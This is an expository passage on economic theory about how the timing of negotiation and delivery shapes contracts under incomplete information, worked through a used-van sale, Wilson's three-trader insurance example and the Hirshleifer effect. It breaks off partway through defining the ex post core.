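# Ex ante, interim and ex post stages in games with incomplete information: when parties negotiate and when contracts are delivered

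## The three stages of information and the two dates of a contract

In a game with incomplete information, people's decisions affect one another and at least one person lacks a relevant fact, such as another's costs or the quality of a good. Two branches of economics deal with agreements in such games. Cooperative game theory studies which binding agreements a group of players would make, and which of those a dissatisfied subgroup could upset. Mechanism design studies what rules that turn people's reports into outcomes can achieve when people may misreport. Timing matters in both, because someone who signs a contract before learning a fact is in a different position from someone who signs afterwards. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how differences in information interact with the timing of commitment to limit contracting. It also matters when people carry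 out a contract, which they may do at signing or later, when they may know more.

The sale of a used van can illustrate the three stages and the two dates. The seller has just inherited the van and has never driven it. A week of driving will show the seller whether the gearbox is good (G) or worn (W). The buyer has asked a mechanic for an opinion, which will be favourable (F) or doubtful (D), and will keep it private. The mechanic is right more often than not. In a month, an official inspection will make both the condition of the gearbox and the mechanic's opinion public.

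A *state* is a full description of everything relevant that is uncertain. Here there are four: GF, GD, WF and WD. A player's *type* is that player's private information, so the seller is of type G or W and the buyer of type F or D. Before either learns anything, both assign the same probabilities to the four states. These probabilities are the *common prior*:

| | Favourable opinion (F) | Doubtful opinion (D) |
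|---|---|---|
| Good gearbox (G) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Worn gearbox (W) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

After the mechanic reports, the buyer revises the probability that the gearbox is good. A favourable opinion has probability 0.6, and a favourable opinion together with a good gearbox has probability 0.4, so a buyer of type F believes the gearbox is good with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. A buyer of type D believes this with probability 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. These are *conditional beliefs*. The seller also forms conditional beliefs, assigning probability 0.8 to a favourable opinion after finding a good gearbox and 0.4 after finding a worn one. With a common prior, the players' beliefs differ only because they have learned different things.

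### Types and partitions

The language of types comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Before him, an analyst describing two firms ignorant of each other's costs faced an infinite regress. Firm 1's decision depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, but also on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by representing everything private about a player, including beliefs, as a single object called the type. A lottery with known probabilities draws all the players' types, and each player sees only their own. The players are then uncertain about the result of a lottery whose odds they all know, and game theory already had tools for analyzing that kind of uncertainty.

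In symbols, player i has a set Tᵢ of possible types, a state is a list t = (t₁, …, tₙ) with one type for each player, and t₋ᵢ is the same list without player i's entry. If p is the common prior, the belief of type tᵢ about the others is

p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(t) / p(tᵢ),

where p(tᵢ) is the total probability of the states in which player i has that type. The construction has a price. Harsanyi showed that a single prior stands behind the players' beliefs only if those beliefs satisfy certain consistency requirements, and arbitrary beliefs need not.

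Robert Wilson, who in 1978 extended the theory of coalitions to economies with private information, used another language. Askoura (2019), in *An interim core for normal form games and exchange economies*, works in it as well. The analyst starts from the set of states and gives each player a *partition*, a division of the states into cells that do not overlap. The player learns which cell contains the true state and nothing finer. For the van:

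- the seller's partition is {GF, GD}, {WF, WD};
- the buyer's partition is {GF, WF}, {GD, WD}.

A player's types define a partition in which two states share a cell whenever the player has the same type in both. Conversely, a partition defines types if we name its cells and treat the names as types, so the seller's cell {GF, GD} becomes type G. Beliefs are the same in both descriptions. In *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023), the probability a type assigns to an event is the prior probability of the part of the event inside that type's cell, divided by the prior probability of the whole cell. For a buyer of type F and the event "the gearbox is good", that part is the single state GF, and the probability is again 0.4/0.6.

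The type model and the partition model are not quite interchangeable. *The Core of Economies with Asymmetric Information* (Lee and Volij, 1997) lists the type model as one special assumption about the set of states, that it consists of all combinations of the players' types. A partition model can also include facts that the players could not work out even by pooling what they know, such as whether the van will break down next winter. Harsanyi removes such facts by averaging payoffs over them. This is harmless as long as no contract refers to them, but if the parties want a clause about a breakdown next winter, the description of the state must again include whether one occurs.

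### What a contract is worth at each stage

An *allocation* x is a contract that lists what each player receives in each state. In state t it prescribes x(t), which gives player i utility uᵢ(x(t), t). Forges and Serrano (2011), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, distinguish three stages at which a player might assess an allocation.

At the *ex ante* stage nobody has private information yet. A player averages over all states with the prior:

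Uᵢ(x) = Σ p(t) uᵢ(x(t), t), summing over every state t.

At the *interim* stage each player knows only their own type, and averages over the types of the others:

Uᵢ(x | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(x(t), t), summing over every t₋ᵢ.

At the *ex post* stage everyone knows the state, so the player uses uᵢ(x(t), t) itself, without averaging. In *Differential information economies*, Allen and Yannelis (2001) write the interim quantity in partition form, as an average over the states in the player's cell.

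Suppose now that the van is worth €9,000 to the buyer with a good gearbox and €3,000 with a worn one, that keeping it is worth €4,000 or €1,000 to the seller, and that both care only about expected money. They consider a sale at a flat €5,000. The buyer's gain depends on when the buyer works it out:

| Stage | What the buyer knows | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Nothing | +€1,000 |
| Interim | Favourable opinion | +€2,000 |
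| Interim | Doubtful opinion | −€500 |
| Ex post | Good gearbox | +€4,000 |
| Ex post | Worn gearbox | −€2,000 |

The ex ante figure is the average of the interim ones, weighted by how likely each type is: 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 500 = 1,000. Harsanyi used this relation to show that a player who picks the best plan ex ante has also picked the best action for each type, apart from types of probability zero. The stage therefore makes no difference to one person's private plan, since a plan can prescribe one action after a favourable opinion and another after a doubtful one. It can matter for a signed sale, which binds both types of buyer to the same deal, because the ex ante average can be positive even when one type loses.

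Whether an ex ante stage exists at all depends on the case. Harsanyi called it unrealistic to assume, as his lottery seems to, that a player exists even briefly without knowing their own type and could commit to something during that time. He also described Reinhard Selten's alternative, in which every type is a separate player who knows their own characteristics from the start, and a lottery then picks who takes part. Battigalli draws a related distinction between genuine incomplete information and asymmetric information about an initial chance event, and notes that the same mathematics may represent both. The distinction matters for bargaining because the heir to the van can sign before driving it, while someone who has driven the same van for ten years has no ex ante date at which to sign. An ex ante calculation on that person's behalf is at best an outsider's way of weighing the interests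 of the different types.

### When the parties sign and when they perform

Lee and Volij observe that a list of the players, with their tastes, endowments and information, does not specify which contracts they can sign or when they carry them out. Askoura divides what is missing into two questions, namely at what stage the players negotiate and at what stage delivery takes place. The *negotiation date* is the stage at which the players bargain and commit to a contract. The *delivery date* is the stage at which they carry out the contract and consume the goods or take the actions it calls for.

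Three stages for each date would make nine combinations. Delivery cannot come before negotiation, and that removes three.

| Negotiation | Delivery ex ante | Delivery interim | Delivery ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | Sale and handover before the test drive and the mechanic's opinion | Sale agreed at once; handover when each side has its private information | Sale agreed at once; handover after the inspection |
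| **Interim** | Impossible | Sale and handover while each side knows only its own part | Sale agreed on private information; handover after the inspection |
| **Ex post** | Impossible | Impossible | Sale and handover after the inspection |

In ex ante delivery, the least familiar case, the parties perform before anyone has learned anything. They have no information to base the outcome on, so the contract must prescribe the same thing in every state, though it may include a coin toss. The players' eventual satisfaction can still vary with the state. The buyer who takes the van at once for €5,000 may have made a good or a bad purchase, but the terms could not depend on which it was.

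Later delivery allows the price to depend on the gearbox's condition. Suppose the price is €5,000 if the gearbox is good and €2,000 if it is worn. The buyer then gains €4,000 or €1,000, and the seller gains €1,000 in either case. Both do better than without a sale in every state, so neither would refuse the contract at any stage. If the contract is delivered after the inspection, both parties know which price applies. If it is delivered before, the price depends on the seller's word, and a seller with a worn gearbox would earn an extra €3,000 by calling it good. The contract then fails *incentive compatibility*, the requirement that no type of any player gains by reporting another type when the others report truthfully. It also fails *measurability*, the requirement that a player's part of the contract be constant across states the player cannot tell apart, because the buyer cannot distinguish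 GF from WF but would pay different prices in them.

Everyone may know the state without a court being able to act on it. A state is *verifiable* if whoever enforces the contract can observe it by the delivery date. According to Forges and Serrano, incentive constraints can be dropped if the state is verifiable ex post but remain necessary if it is not. For example, if both parties could hear the gearbox grinding but no judge would ever take evidence on it, the price clause would be no easier to enforce than before the inspection. From here on, we assume that the enforcer can observe the state when delivery is ex post, unless noted otherwise.

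### Coalitions, objections and the core

When more than two players negotiate, an agreement holds only if no smaller group can do better without it. A *coalition* is any group of players, including a single player or all the players together. An *objection* to a proposed allocation is an alternative that a coalition can carry out alone and that all its members prefer. The *core* is the set of allocations to which no coalition has an objection.

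Suppose everyone knows that the gearbox is good, and add a second buyer, to whom the van is worth €7,000. If the first buyer takes it for €6,000, the seller and the second buyer can object, because both would be better off trading at €6,500. If the second buyer takes it for €6,500, the seller and the first buyer can object with a sale at €8,000. If the first buyer takes it for between €7,000 and €9,000 and the second buyer neither pays nor receives anything, no coalition can improve on the result for all its members. These allocations make up the core. The second buyer gains nothing, but adding this buyer raises the lowest price in the core from €4,000 to €7,000.

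In a sale of goods, a coalition can work out what it would get by trading among its own members. In other games, outsiders' actions can help or hurt the coalition. Under Askoura's cautious definition for those games, a coalition has an objection only if it has a joint strategy that makes every member better off by at least some fixed margin, whatever the outsiders choose. Without the margin, this is the definition of the α-core, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1961.

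All this presupposes complete information. "All its members prefer" has a clear meaning when everyone knows the state, and also ex ante, when each player has one expected utility to compare. At the interim stage, each member can prefer the alternative because of private information, and may learn something from the others' willingness to join.

### Common-knowledge events

Lee and Volij use two envelopes of money to illustrate the difficulty. There are four equally likely states, and each person sees only the amount in their own envelope.

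| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's envelope | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Second person's envelope | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The first person's partition is {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and the second person's is {1, 2}, {3, 4}. In state 3, the first person holds 4 and thinks the other envelope contains 2 or 8, worth 5 on average. The second holds 8 and thinks the other contains 4 or 16, worth 10 on average. Both would like to swap. But someone holding 16 would never agree to swap, so the second person should infer from the first one's consent that the state is 3 and that swapping means giving up 8 for 4. Both people expect to gain only as long as neither thinks about why the other is willing to swap.

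To be safe from this kind of second thought, a mutual gain has to be common knowledge. A *common-knowledge event* for a group is a set of states that every member knows to contain the true one, knows that the others know to contain it, and so on. With partitions, this infinite list of conditions reduces to the requirement that the set be a union of whole cells in every member's partition. In the envelope example, only the full set of four states qualifies. Any such set containing state 3 must also contain state 2, which the first person cannot tell apart from it, and state 4, which the second person cannot. A set containing state 2 must in turn contain state 1. The swap does not benefit both people in every one of the four states, since a person holding 16 loses.

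Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing something. In the van example's state GF, the seller rules out WD because he knows the gearbox is good, and the buyer rules it out because she has a favourable opinion. But the seller thinks the opinion may have been doubtful, in which case the buyer could not rule out WD. Both therefore know that the state is not WD, but the seller does not know that the buyer knows this. The only common-knowledge event is again the full set of states. If the maker had issued a recall notice for some vans of this model, and both parties had read whether this one was on the list, the states would split into two common-knowledge events, "recalled" and "not recalled", and the parties could bargain separately over each.

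Wilson's *coarse core* admits objections only over common-knowledge events, while in his *fine core* the members of a coalition can pool their information.

### A principle to test

The van example suggests that the negotiation date determines how the parties value a contract and who can refuse it, while what can be verified at the delivery date determines which contracts they can carry out.

The *participation constraint* requires that each party expect to do at least as well with the contract as without it, judged at the date on which they can still walk away. Ex ante there is one such constraint for each party, and any flat price between €2,500 and €6,000 satisfies both. At the interim stage, a flat price that suits every type must lie between €4,000, the least that a seller who has found a good gearbox will accept, and €4,500, the most that a buyer with a doubtful opinion will pay. Ex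 post, no flat price is acceptable in every state, because it must be at least €4,000 with a good gearbox and at most €3,000 with a worn one. The price that varies with the gearbox would satisfy the constraints at all three stages, but whether the parties can use it depends on when the contract is delivered.

The literature gives the principle some support. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, classify notions of efficiency by the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare and by whether one recognises incentive constraints, which is close to the same division. Lee and Volij argue that many competing definitions of the core differ in what coalitions can do but agree on how they object. Wilson's allocations, for example, make sense when the true state is verifiable by the time the parties fulfil the contract. Askoura supports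 the principle most directly, by requiring contracts to fit what the players will know when they consume, whereas many earlier models required contracts to fit what the players knew when they negotiated.

The principle could fail in two ways. The first is the envelope problem. If an offer or an acceptance reveals something, the parties' information changes while they negotiate, and the negotiation date alone no longer determines how they value the contract. Forges and Serrano note that the revelation of information remains an issue even when the state is verifiable ex post. The second is enforcement, since a player may break a promise once the state is known, even under a contract that gave nobody a reason to lie. Allen and Yannelis count this among the field's unresolved problems and suggest that the contract should include penalties or an outside enforcer such as a court.

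## One insurance problem negotiated at each of the three stages

The effect of the negotiation date is easiest to see when the delivery date stays fixed. Wilson (1978), in *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy*, gave an example that allows this comparison. Three traders each own some amount of a single good, and the amount depends on the state:

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
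| Trader 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Trader 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Trader 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The total is 9 in every state, so the only uncertainty is how much each trader owns. At the interim stage, each trader can identify only the state in which they own 5. Trader 1, for example, can tell state a from the other two but cannot tell b from c. Delivery is ex post, when an enforcer can observe the state.

In Lee and Volij's version, the three states are equally likely and a trader who consumes x units has utility ln x, which makes the traders risk-averse. Going from 1 unit to 3 adds 1.099 to a trader's utility, but going from 3 to 5 adds only 0.511, so a trader would rather have 3 units for certain than an equal chance of 1, 3 or 5.

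### Signing before anyone is informed

A trader who never trades has an ex ante expected utility of (ln 5 + ln 3 + ln 1)/3 = 0.903, the same as from consuming 2.47 units for certain. The traders can do better by agreeing that whoever ends up with 5 units will give 2 to whoever ends up with 1. Everyone then consumes 3 units in every state and has utility ln 3 = 1.099. At the ex ante stage, each trader is equally likely to give 2 units, receive 2 or do neither, and all three gain by signing.

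No two of them could do better by leaving the third out. Traders 1 and 2 together own 8, 6 or 4 units, depending on the state. If they split the units equally, each has an expected utility of (ln 4 + ln 3 + ln 2)/3 = 1.059, and any other split lowers the average of their two utilities. So at least one of them would be worse off than under the agreement among all three. The same holds for the other pairs.

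### Signing with private information

Now suppose the traders meet at the interim stage and the true state is a. Trader 1 knows this, expects to own 5, and will not sign a contract that leaves Trader 1 with only 3. Trader 2 would refuse for the same reason in state b, and so would Trader 3 in state c, so full insurance is no longer possible in any state.

The other two traders still have a risk to share. Trader 2 thinks the state is a or c and expects to own 3 or 1 with equal probability. Trader 3 thinks it is a or b and expects 1 or 3. Without a contract each has an expected utility of (ln 3 + ln 1)/2 = 0.549. Wilson's solution leaves the owner of 5 alone and has the owner of 3 give one unit to the owner of 1:

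| True state | Keeps 5 | Gives one unit | Receives one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 |
| b | Trader 2 | Trader 3 | Trader 1 |
| c | Trader 3 | Trader 1 | Trader 2 |

Both uninformed traders now consume 2 for certain, which raises their expected utility from 0.549 to ln 2 = 0.693. At the ex ante stage, the contract gives each trader an expected utility of (ln 5 + ln 2 + ln 2)/3 = 0.999. No contract acceptable to every type gives more, because the informed trader must keep at least 5 of the 9 units, and splitting the remaining 4 equally maximizes the average utility of the other two traders, who are risk-averse.

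Trader 1 also has to sign, although none of Trader 1's units will change hands in state a. Trader 2 gives up a unit in state a in return for a unit that Trader 1 would deliver in state c. Trader 1 knows that this delivery will never have to be made, but Trader 2 does not. If Trader 1 announced that the state was a, Trader 2 would know that 3 units were coming and would refuse to give one up. The two uninformed traders could also undo the agreement by sharing what they know, because a is the only state that both consider possible. Wilson therefore concludes that restricting communication before the traders pool their information preserves opportunities for insurance.

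Lee and Volij describe all three traders as strictly preferring the contract to their endowments, but the informed trader, who owns 5, consumes 5 either way and is indifferent. With a small fee that gives the informed trader 5.1 and leaves the others 1.95 each, all three gain, since ln 1.95 = 0.668 is still well above 0.549. The fee could rise until the uninformed traders are left with 1.73 each, when they would no longer benefit.

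With the fee included, every type of every trader wants to sign in every state. The traders therefore learn nothing from each other's signatures, and nobody has the second thoughts that spoiled the exchange of envelopes. Whether the contract also survives an objection by two of the traders depends on what they may tell each other.

A market can do worse than this contract. In a market Wilson considers, traders already have their private information when they exchange claims that each pay one unit in a named state. In state a, Trader 1 knows that claims on b and c will pay nothing and trades them all for claims on a. Trader 1 ends up with 5.79 units, Trader 2 with 1.96 and Trader 3 with 1.25. An uninformed trader is equally likely to get 1.96 or 1.25, so their expected utility is 0.448, less than the 0.549 available without trading. This happens only if nobody infers the state from the prices,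 because traders who did would keep what they own and no insurance would remain. Wilson notes that fixing equal prices for all claims, and barring each trader from dealing in claims on the one state they can recognise, would restore the division into 5, 2 and 2.

### Why delivery has to wait

The traders can sign a contract at the interim stage, but they cannot carry it out then. In state a, Trader 2 does not know whether they own 3 units and must give one away, or own 1 unit and will receive one. Even the ex ante contract, under which everybody consumes 3 units in every state, requires transfers that depend on the state.

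The interim contract satisfies the measurability requirement if we apply it to consumption, despite this problem, because trader 2 cannot tell state a from state c but consumes 2 units in both. The contract violates the requirement if we apply it to transfers, because trader 2 gives up one unit in a and receives one in c. Lee and Volij collect definitions of both kinds from the literature. The two versions are equivalent when traders always know their own endowments, an assumption that Lee and Volij list as optional and that Wilson's example violates.

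### Signing after the state is known

If the traders wait until everyone knows the state, they won't agree on any transfer, because there is only one good, they all want more of it, and any transfer hurts the person who makes it. In state a they keep 5, 3 and 1. The table compares the outcomes, and its last column gives the certain amount that a trader at the ex ante stage would value as much as each outcome.

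| Negotiation date | Owner of 5 consumes | Owner of 3 consumes | Owner of 1 consumes | Ex ante expected utility | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.099 | 3.00 |
| Interim | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.999 | 2.71 |
| Ex post | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.903 | 2.47 |

The traders lose about half of their possible gains from insurance if they wait until the interim stage to negotiate, and the rest if they wait until the ex post stage. People insure each other by giving something up in one state in return for something in another, which they will do only while they consider both states possible. At the interim stage one trader already knows the state, and at the ex post stage all three do.

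The result depends on risk aversion. If the traders cared only about the expected amount, all three rows would be worth 3 to them and the date would not matter. The result also depends on there being only one good. With several goods, people who know the state may still gain by exchanging one good for another, and sometimes they lose nothing by negotiating ex post. The van in the earlier example was worth more to the buyer than to the seller in every state, so they still had a reason to trade after the inspection.

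How much insurance traders lose by delaying negotiation from the ex ante to the interim stage depends on who learns what. Another of Wilson's examples has two traders and two states. The first trader owns 2 units in state a and none in state b, the second owns the reverse, and only the first learns the state. Ex ante they would agree to consume 1 unit each in both states. At the interim stage the first trader refuses in state a, so the second can expect agreement only in state b, where the second would give up a unit. The second therefore refuses too, and all the insurance is lost. Among the three traders, half of it remains because in every state two of them are still uninformed.

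### Publishing information before trade

If somebody publishes the state before the traders meet, they can lose their insurance even though they didn't choose to wait. Economists call this loss the *Hirshleifer effect*, after an argument in Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

The argument starts with a case in which news about the state does no harm. Many identical people own corn and will each own more next year, 200 units in state a or 80 in state b. They can trade claims on next year's corn but cannot produce or store any. Because they are identical, they have no reason to trade. Announcing the state changes the prices of the claims, but everyone still consumes what they own, and expected utility is 9.537 with or without the announcement. A single person who learned the state privately could raise their own expected utility to 10.210 by selling claims they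 knew to be worthless, but this gain would come from the other traders. In *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1967) had taken the analysis of pure exchange no further than this, and concluded that public information has no value to a community that only exchanges goods.

The 1971 paper also considers people who own different mixes of claims. News that state a will occur raises the value of claims on a, which makes people who own many of them richer and people who own mostly claims on b poorer. Before the announcement, nobody knows whether the news will make them richer or poorer. The prospect of news therefore adds what Hirshleifer calls a "distributive risk" to the risk about the state, and people can't trade this added risk away because the news arrives before the market opens. Risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they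 had traded.

Hirshleifer gives no figures for this second case, but they can be calculated for Wilson's traders. An announcement before they negotiate moves them from the first row of the table to the last, and each trader's expected utility falls from 1.099 to 0.903. Each would give up as much as 0.53 units in every state to prevent this. Gottardi and Rahi (2007), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, explain the loss in terms of traders' budgets. Without the news, each trader has a single budget, so Trader 1 can sell 2 units in state a to buy 2 extra units in state b. If they trade after the news, each has a separate budget for each possible announcement and can no longer move income from one state to another.

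The announcement makes everyone worse off only when we judge welfare ex ante. Once state a is public, Trader 1 gains by consuming 5 instead of 3, Trader 2 consumes 3 either way, and Trader 3 loses.

More generally, when people can trade a claim on every state and start out uninformed, a public signal before trade cannot raise ex ante welfare, according to Gottardi and Rahi (2012), a later version of the same paper. Schlee (2001) shows in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy's demand for consumption in each state is the same as if one hypothetical person owned all the wealth. Wilson's traders satisfy this condition before they are informed, since they have the same beliefs and the same logarithmic utility. The hypothetical owner would have 9 units in every state and would not care about the news, although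 each actual trader would give up some consumption to avoid it.

Hirshleifer considered it more realistic that people trade before the news comes out and can trade again afterwards. In that case they have already insured themselves, and in a pure exchange economy they have no reason to want the news or to fear it. News can also be useful when people can invest today's corn to produce more in one state or the other, because they then know which investment to make. This benefit has to be weighed against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, describes a similar trade-off, in which public information helps people protect themselves against a shock but limits how far they can share the risk through trade.

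The effect can also reverse when some claims are missing from the market. A signal that resolves only part of the uncertainty may then help people use the few assets they can buy to protect themselves better against the rest. Gottardi and Rahi show that if enough claims are missing, there is typically one change in public information that makes everyone better off and another that makes everyone worse off. Another exception arises when courts can only partly enforce insurance contracts. *Risk Sharing with Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2020) studies such contracts between people who receive both private and public signals about their future incomes. Better signals of either kind do harm when the other kind carries no information, but better public information can improve the outcome when both kinds are informative.

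## Negotiation after the state is known: the reduction to complete information

Suppose the buyer and the seller of the van wait for the official inspection before they discuss a price. If the gearbox is good, they can agree on any price between the seller's €4,000 and the buyer's €9,000. If it is worn, the range is €1,000 to €3,000. Both parties now know the gearbox's condition from the inspection report, so the mechanic's opinion and the probabilities in the common prior no longer matter.

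The general argument has three premises:

- The state is common knowledge among the negotiators.
- No negotiator has any private information left.
- Each negotiator judges an outcome by what it is worth in the state that has occurred.

If the description of the state is complete and the state is common knowledge, no party has private information. This condition is still worth stating separately, because people often agree on the facts of a case while hiding something else, such as how long they can wait.

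Under these premises, each player's partition consists of single states, and each state is a common-knowledge event. A coalition can therefore object in one state without considering any other, and all its members know what the others prefer. The game splits into one ordinary game per state. Askoura notes that the ex post situation corresponds to complete information.

Each of these games has the usual solutions, such as the core for coalitions or the *Nash bargaining solution* for two parties, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. When both care only about money, they split the gains equally, so the van sells for €6,500 with a good gearbox and €2,000 with a worn one. The analyst needs neither beliefs about the state nor truth-telling constraints, because everyone already knows the state.

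### Knowing the facts without common knowledge

Suppose the inspector mails the report to both parties, and neither knows whether the other has read it. Even if both know that the gearbox is good, the seller may still hope to learn something from the buyer's offers, or the buyer may try to exploit the seller's supposed ignorance.

*Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining* (Feinberg and Skrzypacz, 2005) shows that such doubts can delay an agreement. In the model, a seller who has no use for an object repeatedly names a price, which the buyer accepts or rejects. The buyer knows whether the object's value to him is high or low. The seller may have learned that it is high, but the buyer cannot tell whether the seller has learned this.

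In a numerical version, the buyer's value is €9,000 or €3,000, and three cases are equally likely: the value is low and the seller is uninformed, the value is high and the seller is uninformed, or the value is high and the seller knows it. The average gain from trade is €7,000. If there were no delay, an informed seller would get about €9,000. An uninformed seller could imitate an informed one and get €9,000 from a high-value buyer and €3,000 from a low-value buyer, or €6,000 on average. Over the three cases, the seller would expect €7,000, which is the entire gain. But a high-value buyer could hold out briefly and get a price near €3,000 from an uninformed seller. The buyer would gain about €6,000 in that case, or €2,000 on average over the three cases. The two sides' expected gains would then total €9,000, but trade creates only €7,000, so some of the gain must be lost through delay.

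The result holds for equilibria that restrict what the buyer may infer from unexpected offers. It also assumes that once the parties share a belief that someone has a particular type, they get what they would get if that type were the only one possible. When the seller turns out to be informed, this amounts to assuming the reduction to complete information from then on. When the seller turns out to be uninformed, the buyer's value is still private, so the parties go on bargaining with incomplete information on one side. The delay disappears if every type of seller has at least a slight doubt about the buyer's value.

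In a partition model, a state that every player knows is common knowledge, because each player's cell contains that state alone. The high-value buyer facing an informed seller knows the value of the object but not the state, because the state includes what the seller knows. The reduction can therefore fail when every player knows the physical facts but some player does not know the state.

### States that a court cannot observe

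A contract signed after the inspection can say that the buyer pays €6,500 and receives the van, and a judge can enforce it without knowing the gearbox's condition. If the contract is signed before the inspection and the price depends on the gearbox, the judge has to find out which price applies. When both parties can observe the state but a court cannot, the earlier contract may therefore be unenforceable, while a contract signed after the inspection is unaffected.

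The earlier contract could require both parties to report the condition of the gearbox and fine them both if their reports differ. Each would then do best to report the truth if the other did. Unforeseen contingencies need not be an obstacle either. According to *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, parties who cannot describe the physical possibilities in advance can specify the possible payoffs and fill in the physical details once the state is realized. In the paper's models, they can achieve the same payoffs as if they had been able to describe the possibilities in advance, provided that they do not renegotiate.

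That proviso is hard to satisfy. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, conclude that the parties' freedom to rescind a contract and negotiate a new one severely limits the revisions that the original contract can provide for. In the van example, if the fines go to a third party, the buyer and seller would both rather tear up the contract than pay them. Someone who expects this has less reason to fear the fine, so bargaining after the state is known can affect contracts that people sign long before.

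### Risk about which everyone is equally ignorant

The inspection does not show whether the van will break down next winter. Suppose a van with a good gearbox has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down. It is worth €7,200 to the buyer if it breaks down and €9,200 if it doesn't, so its expected value is €9,000, as before. If both parties know these odds and care only about expected money, they can bargain as though the van were worth €9,000 for certain. Askoura makes a similar adjustment when people will learn only part of the state before delivery, by redefining the states to distinguish only what people will learn.

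If the buyer is risk-averse, the parties can do better with a warranty. The seller could promise to pay €2,000 after a breakdown in return for a price at least €200 higher. The parties still bargain with complete information, but each judges the contract by its expected utility given what they both know. They are still at the ex ante stage with respect to the breakdown, so they can insure each other. The reduction would fail if one of them knew more about the odds, as a seller who had driven the van through the previous winter might.

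### Adopting the ex post solution too early

Parties who meet before the state is public might agree to do whatever they would have agreed on if they had known the state. Their contract then specifies an outcome for every state, but they still need a way to establish which state has occurred.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Myerson Mechanism Design*, presents Roger Myerson's example of a seller who has 100 units of a good and is the only one who knows its quality. The last column adds the price that splits the gains equally.

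| Quality | Value to seller, per unit | Value to buyer, per unit | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $40 | $50 | $45 |
| Low | $20 | $30 | $25 |

If quality is public, the seller sells all 100 units and each side gains $500. If the price depends on the seller's report, a seller with low-quality units can report high quality, sell units worth $20 for $45 each, and gain $2,500.

At these prices, the seller would have reason to report honestly only if the contract limited sales after a report of high quality to 20 units. A low-quality seller would then gain $500 from either report. But a high-quality seller would keep 80 units worth $10 more apiece to the buyer. Changing the prices can only partly solve the problem. If neither party is to lose in either state, a low-quality seller can gain at most $1,000 by telling the truth, because the buyer will pay no more than $30 per unit. The price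 for high quality must be at least $40 per unit, so a low-quality seller who lies gains at least $20 per unit. The contract can therefore transfer at most 50 high-quality units.

When an enforcer can observe the state at delivery, the parties can carry out the ex post solution without relying on reports. They may still have reason to choose something else. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, describe a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier who will share a profit. Each knows whether its own product will be old or new and thinks that the other's is equally likely to be either. The manufacturer cares about expected money, while the supplier is risk-averse and gets utility √y from an income of y. If the profit is m, the Nash solution maximizes (m − y)√y, which gives the supplier one third:

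| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Old components** | Profit $12m, supplier gets $4m | Profit $12m, supplier gets $4m |
| **New components** | Profit $9m, supplier gets $3m | Profit $15m, supplier gets $5m |

At the interim stage, a supplier with an old chip expects to be paid either $3 million or $4 million, and one with a new chip expects either $4 million or $5 million. Fixed payments of $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one would remove this risk. Both types of manufacturer would still pay $4 million on average, so the supplier would gain at no cost to them. De Clippel and colleagues find that contracts built from the ex post Nash solution are generically inefficient at the interim stage in smooth bargaining problems.

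### Four uses of "ex post"

The term "ex post" can describe the date of a negotiation or a property of a contract that people signed much earlier.

| Use | Meaning | Example with the van |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post negotiation | The parties bargain once everyone knows the state | They discuss the price after the inspection |
| Ex post efficiency | In no state could someone gain without making another party worse off | The buyer always gets the van, at a flat price of €5,000 |
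| Ex post equilibrium | Nobody who learned the others' types would want to change their own action, given the others' strategies | The seller reports truthfully when the report has no effect on the price |
| Ex post participation | In every state, each party does at least as well as without the contract | The price is €5,000 for a good gearbox and €2,000 for a worn one |

A contract can satisfy one of these properties and fail another. The flat price is ex post efficient because the van always goes to the person who values it more, but it fails ex post participation because the buyer loses money if the gearbox is worn.

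Ex post equilibrium is also stricter than incentive compatibility. Suppose a contract pays the seller a €100 bonus if the seller's report on the gearbox matches the mechanic's opinion. A seller with a good gearbox expects a favourable opinion with probability 0.8, and a seller with a worn one expects a doubtful opinion with probability 0.6. Both do best to report truthfully, so the bonus is incentive compatible. But a seller who truthfully reports a good gearbox and then learns that the mechanic was doubtful will regret having told the truth, so truthful reporting is not an ex post equilibrium.

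Assuming something close to ex post equilibrium can make interim bargaining look like ex post bargaining. De Clippel and colleagues make this point about a 2016 model by Akira Okada, in which players take turns making offers and their agreements approach the ex post Nash solution as the players become more patient. Okada assumes, among other things, that a player's offers do not depend on what the player has learned from earlier offers. De Clippel and colleagues think such assumptions are very strong and help explain the result.

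### The ex post core

For coalitions that exchange goods, the reduction leads to the *ex post core*. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2000), in *Rational expectations equilibria and the ex-post core of an economy*, define it as the set of allocations to which no coalition has an objection in any state. Let eᵢ(t) be the goods that player i owns in state t. A coalition S has an ex post objection to x in state t if there are bundles yᵢ for its members such that

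Σ yᵢ ≤ Σ eᵢ(t), summing over the members of S, and

uᵢ(yᵢ, t) > uᵢ(xᵢ(t), t) for every member of S.

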